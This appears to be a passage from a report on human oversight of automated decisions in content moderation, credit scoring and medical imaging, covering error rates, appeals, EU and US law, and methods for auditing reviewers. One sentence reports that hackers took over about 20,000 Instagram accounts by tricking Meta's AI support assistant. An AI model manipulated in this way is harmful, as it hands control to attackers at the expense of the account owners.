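TikTok's level of automation is higher than Meta's June figure, at least for removals. It removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026). The company had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. *TikTok continues to add users in EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that it gained 9 million users there over the same six months, reaching 189 million.

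The 41% cut in moderators does not by itself show that moderation got worse. The number of moderators rose by 64 in the latest half-year, so the decline may have stopped. The 94.1% figure covers only removals, so it leaves out posts that reviewers examined and kept. A platform could automate nearly all its removals and still have people examine most of the doubtful posts.

### What the published error rates measure

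Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the company's precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. Roughly one action in 11 or 12 was therefore a mistake. In its March report, Meta used a more flattering measure, saying it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in late 2025.

The two figures are compatible. If users post 200 billion items and Facebook removes 1 billion of them, a precision of 91% means 90 million wrongful removals. That is 0.045% of everything posted but 9% of removals, and the second percentage is the one that matters to someone whose post has been removed. An average can also hide a brief rise in errors. Meta says that a bug more than doubled its wrongful removals for a "very brief period" in late 2025.

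Precision doesn't count the violations a platform misses. To track those, Meta publishes prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Some of the fall may instead come from a change in measurement, since Meta said in March that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence too and that later reports would reflect this. A change in labelling alone can move the figure. On Instagram, the same measure appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because Meta had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples.

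### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

The DSA reports also show how often platforms reverse their own decisions when users complain. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives these figures for the second half of 2025, with Facebook and Instagram combined.

| Platform | Complaints | Fully or partly reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | 36% |
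| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 12% |

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing in these reports to an error rate that platforms calculate for themselves. The table doesn't establish that TikTok makes almost five times as many mistakes as YouTube, because platforms define complaints differently and receive different kinds. YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in those six months, so it may receive more hopeless appeals. On a marketplace such as Amazon, some reversals may happen because sellers supply a missing document, in which case the original decision was reasonable.

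The larger problem is that most people never appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, and its reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 50 | 200 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 20 | 10 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 20 | 10 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 50% | 50% |
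| Share of removals that the platform reverses | 2% | 1% |

The platform makes four times as many mistakes in language B as in language A. But appeals succeed at the same rate in both languages, and a smaller share of removals is reversed in B, which makes moderation in B look more accurate. Speakers of B appeal less often, perhaps because the form is badly translated or because their earlier appeals failed. In B, 190 people with good grounds for an appeal never make one, compared with 30 in A.

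Real figures vary just as much with the denominator. TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, according to businesscafe.lk's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reinstatements were 4.8% of removals, about a tenth of the 46% success rate for European complaints. Neither percentage is TikTok's error rate, although in an earlier DSA report, TikTok (2023) described appeal outcomes as the relevant measure of how well its automated moderation worked.

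Outside bodies see an even smaller and less typical sample. In the second half of 2025, platforms decided about 3,000 internal complaints for every dispute that went to such a body. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes, 85.5% of them against the platform. In the first half of that year, the rate for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok was 52%, according to the European Commission. The rate could have risen because platforms got worse, because users brought stronger cases, or because the later figure covers more platforms. Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that Appeals Centre Europe alone found platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases, and that its arbitrators complained of striking, recurring problems.

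Appeals are good for finding recurring problems. If 300 people appeal in a week because a machine has misclassified a town's name as a slur, the platform can fix the rule and restore all the affected posts, including those whose owners never appealed. To estimate its error rate, the platform has to re-examine a random sample of all its removals, whether or not the owners appealed. If it trains a machine on appeals, it should add cases from that sample, or the machine will learn mostly from users who complain.

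### Harm to moderators

Some moderators watch footage of killings, child abuse and suicides for hours a day. In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Low-paid staff in poorer countries do much of this work, and critics have called Sama, Meta's longtime contractor in Kenya, a sweatshop.

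The harm that graphic posts do to reviewers is a reason to automate some reviews even when the machine is no more accurate than a person. In the referral rule based on expected costs, the cost of a review should include this harm. At a review cost of 0.1, the platform in the earlier example referred posts that scored between 0.05 and 0.62. If the cost is 0.3 for a graphic post, the platform refers only those that score between 0.11 and 0.46.

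Automation doesn't end people's exposure to graphic material, because they still have to label it to train and test the software. It may also concentrate that exposure, since the software removes the obvious cases and leaves the remaining reviewers with videos that need close attention, such as those where they must tell a real killing from a scene in a film. A platform should therefore track how many hours each reviewer spends on graphic material, as well as how many reviewers it employs.

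Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the blogger Charles Arthur's complaint that critics object to the trauma when people moderate, and to the loss of jobs and accountability when AI does. Heer agrees that Meta will be criticised either way, but blames the company for building platforms too large to manage. The objections mostly concern different posts, which makes them easier to reconcile than this suggests. The trauma comes from graphic material, much of which a machine can recognise. Accountability matters most for political speech, satire and insults, which seldom traumatise anyone who reads a few of them. Footage of war crimes is a difficult exception because it is horrifying and also has to be judged in context.

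### The case for a person on appeal

The civil-liberties case for human appeal holds even if people are no more accurate than automated systems on average. Suspending an account cuts its owner off from an audience, sometimes during the only hours when reaching that audience matters. The owner should be able to explain the post to someone who can understand the explanation and has the authority to change the decision. Human appeal also makes it easier to hold a platform responsible, because someone has to give a reason for rejecting an appeal.

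Human review adds little without new information, however. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals don't appear to let users give explanations or supporting evidence, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A reviewer in such a system has to judge the journalist's clip on much the same information as the machine had. Letting users explain in a text box why a post should stay up might improve these decisions more than adding staff would.

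EU law already requires qualified staff to supervise complaint decisions, but the usual objection to having people review appeals is that they can't get through tens of millions as quickly as a machine can. A machine could review each appeal first and be allowed to restore posts but not to reject appeals. A person would then review any appeal the machine hadn't granted. If the machine had settled the 46% of complaints that led TikTok to reverse its decision in the second half of 2025, people would have had to review the other 8.3 million. At two minutes each, that would have taken about 370 full-time reviewers, equivalent to a tenth of the company's current moderators for the EU.

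Attackers can also trick a machine that has the power to undo decisions. Hutchinson reports that hackers broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts in 2026 by tricking Meta's AI support assistant. Appeals involving suspected scams, stolen accounts or child abuse should therefore skip the automatic first look and go straight to a person, because wrongly granting one could do serious harm. The post or account should stay down until that person decides.

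## Legal duties and other reasons to keep a person in the decision

In the European Union, a platform may remove a post automatically, but a person must help decide any complaint about the removal. For loans, European law restricts automating even the initial decision. American law lets lenders automate the whole process, as long as they can explain a refusal. Few of these rules depend on whether involving a person improves the decision.

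### Credit decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Laux and Ruschemeier list three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has consented. A lender that relies on a contract or consent must still let the applicant give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

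Having a loan officer sign off on the machine's answer does not necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose score had led a bank to refuse a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

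Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. An assistant design could therefore fall under Article 22. Suppose loan officers at two banks may override any low score, but they lend to 1 in 100 low-scoring applicants at one bank and 20 in 100 at the other. The first bank looks much like the one in the SCHUFA case. The second is harder to classify because the court set no percentage.

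This test measures the score's influence, so a bank with an excellent score and sensible officers who seldom disagree with it faces more legal risk than a bank with a poor score. The German banks' traffic lights raise the same problem, because a refusal may legally count as automated if advisers always follow a red light. Yellow-light cases are safer because they go to a risk analyst.

A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with explanations. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in intelligible form, which of her data were used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a mathematical formula would not. If Dun & Bradstreet claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court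 or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, goes further for ordinary consumer loans. Whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for an explanation, give their view and have the lender review the decision. The lender therefore owes this review whether the model assists a person or makes the decision alone.

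The Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from an Austrian labour organisation, describes the proposal as a move away from a general ban on automated decisions. Under it, a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. Member states seem reluctant. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, their first compromise draft left the change out, and Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a revised draft restated the Article 22 right, with exceptions. According to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), governments agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, but Parliament still had none four days later. Until the two agree on a text, the existing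 Article 22 applies.

### Britain and the United States

Britain has already loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a lender may generally automate credit decisions unless they rely on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The lender must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment, contest it and get a person to intervene. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature doesn't exempt a British lender from these duties either.

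American federal law entitles a refused loan applicant to reasons but not to a human reviewer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to reply to a completed application, and a refused applicant can get the specific principal reasons. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. The lender must give the reasons that actually determined the decision, which are difficult to identify when its model combines thousands of variables. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to claims that a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than another, but the order does not change the duty to give reasons.

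California has rules on automated decisions that businesses already using such systems must follow from January 2027. The rules list loans as significant decisions, but the state's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, so they will not cover much ordinary lending. Their definition of human involvement is still useful. It requires a person to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

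### Medical devices and liability

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let a clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them. Transpara and every other program that analyses mammograms or X-rays would therefore be a regulated device in the United States, however carefully a radiologist checks its results. A language model that suggests diagnoses from written notes might be exempt.

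The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Under the earlier version, software that gives a single recommendation, with no list of alternatives, counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. The exemption still assumes that a clinician who can check the advice will do so, which the 2025 trial in Pakistan gives reason to doubt.

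European device law does not require a doctor to read every image, as the certificate for Vara's autonomous mammogram reports shows. But under the GDPR, significant automated decisions based on health data need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Clearing a mammogram probably counts as significant, since a missed cancer can be fatal. A screening programme that clears mammograms without a doctor reading them would therefore probably need consent forms or legislation, as well as a change in its national guidelines.

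A doctor who makes the final decision usually remains liable for negligence, whatever the machine recommended. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), describes an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults considered an invented malpractice case. When the machine had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. Doctors got no similar protection from rejecting a recommendation of unusual care. A radiologist who dismisses a machine's flag also leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use. Liability may therefore encourage radiologists to defer to the machine even when their own evidence is better.

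When no doctor takes part in the decision, the manufacturer bears more of the risk. The maker of IDx-DR, the autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. A hospital that chose a reckless threshold for leaving images unread could presumably still be liable.

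### Complaints about moderation

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints and forbids platforms from making those decisions solely by automated means. Small companies are exempt. The original removal can be fully automated, but the platform must tell the user if it was.

The article doesn't specify how much a person must do. A reviewer who reads each complaint clearly does enough, and a supervisor who approves 5,000 machine decisions with one click probably doesn't, but a court would have to decide the minimum. At two minutes per complaint, TikTok would need nearly 700 full-time reviewers to read all its complaints.

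The article does not exempt decisions in the user's favour either. If a machine restored posts on appeal and passed only the remaining complaints to people, its reinstatements would still be complaint decisions, so staff would at least have to supervise them. A platform could avoid this requirement by having the machine recheck removals before anyone complains.

Article 22 of the GDPR can also apply to moderation. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court held that it covered X's automatic "shadowban" of a Dutch user, which had made the user's account harder to find. American federal law has no general counterpart to Article 22.

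### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The main duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

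| Use | High-risk? | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes, by name | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software that needs outside certification as a medical device | Yes, as a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Ordinary content moderation | No | – |

So in December 2026 Article 14 does not yet bind any of the three. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the dates when it postponed both sets of duties. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* adds that lawmakers considered moving medical devices out of the main high-risk regime and decided against it. The credit category covers only individuals, so a machine that sets credit limits for companies is not covered.

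Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A lender could launch a model in November 2027 and avoid changing it to stay exempt. This would be a poor way to save on compliance, because credit models can go out of date quickly, as the pandemic showed. The exemption's usefulness will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining on new data as a significant change.

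Article 14 of the AI Act requires a person to approve each decision only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match. For other systems, people can oversee the system as a whole. A screening programme that monitors its software and can return to full reading by radiologists might comply even though nobody reads the cleared mammograms. A decider design in lending might comply too, but would still breach the GDPR if none of the exceptions in Article 22 applied. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that a lender can satisfy the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making an automated decision under the SCHUFA test.

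### Ordering people to resist automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The only one it names is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It doesn't mention ignoring good advice, which was the more common mistake among the 227 radiologists who worked with CheXpert. A maker worried about Article 14 could fill the screen with warnings that the output may be wrong. Reviewers would then override the system more often, and their unnecessary overrides would harm the hospital or lender and the people it serves.

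The duty also falls on the maker, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The maker designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the hospital or lender sets the workload and trains the staff. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that these organisations also have to deal with the causes they control.

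Enforcement will be hard. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since a careful reviewer sometimes agrees with a wrong output too. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would be expensive, and many decisions have no agreed reference answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could check the records for signs such as implausibly fast decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that a maker must do more than issue a warning, because the Act requires oversight to be effective.

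Most of these difficulties come from trying to reconstruct a single past case. An organisation that records its reviewers' first judgements, and tests the reviewers on cases with known answers, would have evidence from hundreds of decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier call testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. They propose that the Act's technical standards should at least refer to current research on how people work with AI. There is still time for this, because only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

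### Green's objection

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they can do harm. Green argues that people mostly can't oversee algorithms in the way the policies expect, so the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt algorithms they should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the employee overseeing the algorithm rather than on the vendor or the managers who bought it.

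Suppose a hospital buys a program that misses one cancer in ten, and the hospital tells its radiologists to check every result without giving them extra time. On paper, the radiologists are now responsible for the cancers the program misses. Practitioners have noticed similar thinking in companies. One, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complained that too many people regard human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

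Green's argument about governments applies unevenly to private companies. A lender loses money when its model approves people who default, so it has a reason to find those errors even if no law requires oversight. It has much less reason to look for applicants the model refused who would have repaid. Similarly, a platform loses little from any one wrongful removal.

The usual reply is that bad oversight should be improved. Warnings attached to individual recommendations helped physicians in the 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, and selective automation did better than the machine alone in the fact-checking experiment. Green's own remedy is partly in line with this reply. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the task and that its proposed form of oversight works, and the public would then have a say before the agency adopted the algorithm.

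People still disagree about what to do before anyone has the evidence. Green would keep the algorithm out until then. That is sensible if the existing process works well, but the rule doesn't require evidence that it does. The car lender's underwriters would have kept their jobs under such a rule, although their loans defaulted more often than the machine's. It would be fairer to require the same evidence from people working alone. Testing does little about misplaced blame, so an organisation should name a manager who is accountable for the choice of machine, the threshold and the reviewers' workload.

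### Acceptance and being heard

A reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy might still be worth having if people are more willing to use or accept a machine that a person can correct. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova summarise an experiment with 292 students at ETH Zurich in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs). The students used short profiles to predict how well others had done in a maths test, and could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. Sele and Chugunova matched the two sources so that their estimates were almost identical, and told the students that they were equally accurate on average.

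The students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate as it stood, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, though the loss after advice from the model was small enough to be due to chance. The students were also less likely to adjust an estimate when its error was large, which is when a correction would have been most useful.

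Higher uptake could not improve accuracy in this experiment, because the alternative was just as good, but it might in a workplace where the machine is more accurate than staff. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time, staff without it are right 80% of the time, and staff use it for 66% of cases. Overall accuracy is 86.6%. If a right to adjust the machine's answers raises use to 73% and the adjustments do no harm, accuracy rises to 87.3%. The gain disappears if adjustments lower accuracy on the machine's cases by about one percentage point. An employer that can require staff to use the machine has even less to gain from letting them adjust its answers.

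Letting people adjust a model's output within limits may offer a compromise. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could change its forecasts even slightly. A lender might let officers change a recommended credit limit by up to 10% and require evidence for larger changes.

These experiments measured acceptance among the people making the predictions. A refused borrower or a suspended user may care more about having a say. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students worked towards a goal that an experimenter set. Some could comment before the experimenter decided on the goal, some only afterwards and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards, when it was too late to change the goal, still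 thought it fairer than those who never commented.

This supports giving people a hearing, but it also means a lender could make refusals more acceptable by having a sympathetic employee listen and then change nothing, which is close to what Green fears. A hearing is more valuable when the facts can change the result, as they did for the German bank customer with the severance payment. A platform that doesn't let users explain their posts gives them little chance to be heard or to change the result.

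Accountability also requires the person named on the decision to be able to say why the applicant was refused and which new facts would have led to a different answer. If the only reason they can give is that the machine recommended refusal, the organisation, rather than that person, should answer for the decision.

### Signs that a review is real

Europe's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement requires a person with the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture does not count. A Dutch appeal court applied this idea in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic.

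A person's authority to overrule the machine depends partly on incentives. A loan officer who may approve a red-light case but needs two managers' signatures has less authority than the rules suggest, as does a moderator who loses a bonus for disagreeing with the machine.

A lender can easily check whether its reviewers have enough time. If three reviewers with six productive hours a day must confirm 1,000 loan refusals daily, they have about 65 seconds for each. That may be enough to spot a mistyped income, but not to read an applicant's explanation, check a document and phone a bank. The lender should either hire more reviewers or send them fewer cases and describe the remaining decisions as automatic.

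The reviewer also needs to see the facts that the machine used and anything the applicant, patient or user wants to add, and needs a way to ask questions. A reviewer who has only the score can catch few errors that a second run of the software would miss.

Finally, some overrides should occur. If the machine is wrong on 2% of cases and a reviewer catches half of these errors, the reviewer will override one case in 100 on average. A run of 50 cases without an override would happen about 60% of the time, so it is no cause for concern, but a run of 300 would happen only about 5% of the time and deserves a closer look. The organisation should not set a minimum override rate, though, because a reviewer can meet it by rejecting correct outputs.

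## Measuring each reviewer's accuracy and consistency

Counting a reviewer's overrides does not show whether any of them were right. To learn how often reviewers make mistakes, an organisation needs cases with trustworthy answers and a fair way to compare people. Harrison Dupré quotes Meta's claim that its AI makes fewer mistakes than people, which also depends on how accurately Meta measured people's mistakes.

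### An audit in five steps

1. Assign cases at random. Software picks the reviewer from everyone on shift with the right language or specialty. If the best radiologist gets all the difficult scans, that radiologist may make the most mistakes.
2. Insert seeded cases, which are cases with a known answer that the organisation places unannounced in a reviewer's queue.
3. Send a share of ordinary cases to two reviewers who cannot see each other's verdict. A second reviewer who knows the first verdict may simply go along with it. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, suggest measuring this effect by showing the earlier verdict to one group of reviewers and hiding it from another.
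4. Repeat some cases to the same person a few weeks later, when they have probably forgotten them.
5. Have a senior panel settle the disputes. The panel should also examine some cases on which both reviewers agreed, since two people can make the same mistake.

Seniority is a poor guide to who should sit on the panel. In *Can clinicians identify community-acquired pneumonia on ultralow-dose CT?*, ten clinicians each judged 128 scans after a training course. The five junior clinicians matched a radiologist's verdict 82% of the time, and the five consultants 74%. Accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount with experience, but the results give no reason to assume that the consultants were better.

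The audit takes much longer where reviewers handle few cases. A moderator who judges 360 posts a day, 2% of them seeded, will complete 100 seeded cases in about three weeks. At the same rate, a credit analyst who reviews 25 applications a day would need 200 working days. A lender therefore has to seed a larger share of applications or give its analysts a separate test.

### Finding cases with a known answer

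TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* warns that seeded cases must look exactly like ordinary ones. This is difficult when reviewers check a user's history, or when an old post contains a threat whose date has passed. In a hospital, reading a seeded scan also takes time away from real patients, and somebody might act on the resulting report.

Everyone who reads mammograms for British breast screening must take an announced test called PERFORMS, which provides 60 cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). The scores seem to reflect ordinary performance, although people may try harder on a test than at work. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their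 screening results. Readers who found many cancers at work scored higher than readers who found few cancers and called back many healthy women.

The largest body of evidence on unannounced cases comes from airports, where software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, which 728 security officers at a European airport had judged over four years, and the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers whose detection rate on inserted items was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of detecting the real item in a covert test. But officers found a larger share of the inserted items than of the real ones, so the scores are better for comparing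 officers than for estimating how many weapons get through.

The airport scores covered only detection. An officer who flagged every bag would have scored 100%, so a seeded set should contain harmless cases as well.

Pinterest scores reviewers and language models against a "golden set" of posts that experts have labeled. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for adult content, the majority verdict of three ordinary reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, was 0.9 points more accurate than the single reviewer. It caught a larger share of the violations (by 13.5 points) but also wrongly flagged a larger share of the acceptable posts (by 16.5 points).

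Violations are much more common in that set than on the platform, so a reviewer's overall error rate on it will differ from their error rate in ordinary work. Suppose a reviewer misses 18% of violations and wrongly removes 2% of acceptable posts. Their overall error rate is 10% on a set where half the posts are violations, but 2.8% in a queue where 5% are. Reporting the two kinds of error separately avoids the problem.

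Lenders have the most trouble finding cases with known answers. Because of selective labels, they don't know whether refused applicants would have repaid, and a default doesn't prove that an approval was a mistake. If a lender rightly accepts loans with a 10% risk of default, about one in ten will default. The judgment of a panel that doesn't know the outcome is a fairer test of an officer's single decision than the outcome itself, but repayment is the better test over hundreds of loans.

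### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two moderators independently judge the same 1,000 posts.

| | Moderator B removes | Moderator B keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator A removes | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Moderator A keeps | 40 | 860 | 900 |

They agree on 92% of the posts, which sounds reassuring. But if each had removed 10% at random, they would both have removed 1% and both have kept 81%, and so would have agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

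kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The moderators agreed on 92% of posts, and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so their kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. They disagreed about 80 of the 140 posts that at least one of them wanted to remove.

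The clinicians who looked for pneumonia had a similar kappa, 0.54, although they agreed with the radiologist on only 78% of scans. More than half of those scans showed pneumonia, so chance alone would have produced agreement on only about 52%.

Kappa also changes with how common violations are, even if the reviewers don't change at all. If two moderators each catch 80% of violations, wrongly remove 2% of acceptable posts, and make their mistakes independently, their kappa is 0.62 when 10% of posts are violations and 0.22 when 1% are. A manager who compared two queues by kappa alone might retrain the moderators on the queue with fewer violations, even though they are as accurate as the others.

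Within one set of cases, kappa can help identify a badly worded question. Yang and colleagues used synthetic data in which three reviewers filled in a form about 1,528 products. A version of kappa for several reviewers was 0.65 on one question and 0.09 on another. If all the reviewers disagree with each other on the same question, the wording is more likely to be the cause than the reviewers are.

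Repeated cases help explain the rest of the disagreement. The two moderators in the table disagree on 8% of posts. Suppose each also contradicts their own earlier verdict on 6% of repeated posts. Two people with identical standards and this much inconsistency would disagree with each other on 6% of posts, so different standards account for only the other two percentage points. Training both moderators to the same standard would then reduce disagreement only a little, while shorter shifts or more time per post might reduce it more.

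### How much is luck

If a reviewer gets 5 of 100 seeded cases wrong, the 95% confidence interval for their true error rate is roughly 2% to 11%. With 20 errors in 400 cases, the interval is about 3% to 8%, and with 50 in 1,000 it is about 4% to 7%.

If 50 reviewers all have a true error rate of 5% and each judges 100 seeded cases, about three will make nine or more mistakes and about two will make at most one. These differences would be due to chance, so they would not justify retraining the three or promoting the two.

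The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied probably differed less than they appear to, both in their diagnoses and in their responses to the machine's flags, because many of them read few scans. A quarter found a blood clot in fewer than 4.4% of scans and another quarter in more than 12.5%, but the median radiologist read fewer than four of these scans a month. Before the machine arrived, at least a quarter had diagnosed no clots. If one scan in ten shows a clot, a radiologist who reads ten scans has a 35% chance of seeing none.

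Breast screening has the same difficulty because cancer is rare. *Look how far we have come* reports a rate of 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women in rich countries and notes that audits can take several years to classify a reader. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 40 cancers at the lower rate. If the radiologist missed eight of them, the true miss rate could be from 9% to 36%.

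Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 to 189 seeded images per officer, depending on the half-year, and reaching 0.9 took 357 to 728. They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for one person, such as compulsory retraining.

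The required numbers rose over the four years because the officers' scores improved. As average detection neared 90%, most scores bunched near the top, which made it harder to tell officers apart. Buser and colleagues could not determine whether the officers had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when this happens.

Until a reviewer has judged enough cases, the organisation should assume that an extreme score is partly luck. If reliability is 0.7, the average error rate is 5% and one reviewer's measured rate is 10%, the best estimate of that reviewer's true rate is 5% + 0.7 × (10% − 5%), or 8.5%.

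### Strictness and skill

Two equally skilled reviewers may still make different decisions because one is stricter, meaning more inclined to flag a case. The stricter reviewer misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms, which is also the effect of lowering a threshold.

*Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021) found that radiologists in India generally cleared more healthy patients and missed more tuberculosis than radiologists in the United States. This looks like a difference in how readily they flag doubtful X-rays. Tuberculosis is common in India, so flagging every doubtful X-ray would send an overwhelming number of people for tests. American radiologists have more reason to flag doubtful cases, because the aim is to prevent outbreaks of a disease that is rare there.

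*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) showed that differences in skill can also produce different diagnosis rates. The researchers studied radiologists looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays in American veterans' hospitals. Which radiologist read an X-ray depended largely on who was working, so radiologists at the same hospital had comparable patients. The researchers could not tell which diagnoses were false alarms, but they could count misses, meaning patients whom a radiologist had cleared but who were diagnosed with pneumonia within days.

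This invented example shows why the misses are so informative. Each radiologist reads 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia.

| Radiologist | Pneumonia found | Pneumonia missed | False alarms | Total diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 60 | 150 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 80 | 150 |

B may be as skilled as A and just stricter. C diagnoses pneumonia in more patients than A does but still misses more cases. Greater strictness can't explain this, so C must be worse at telling X-rays with pneumonia from those without it.

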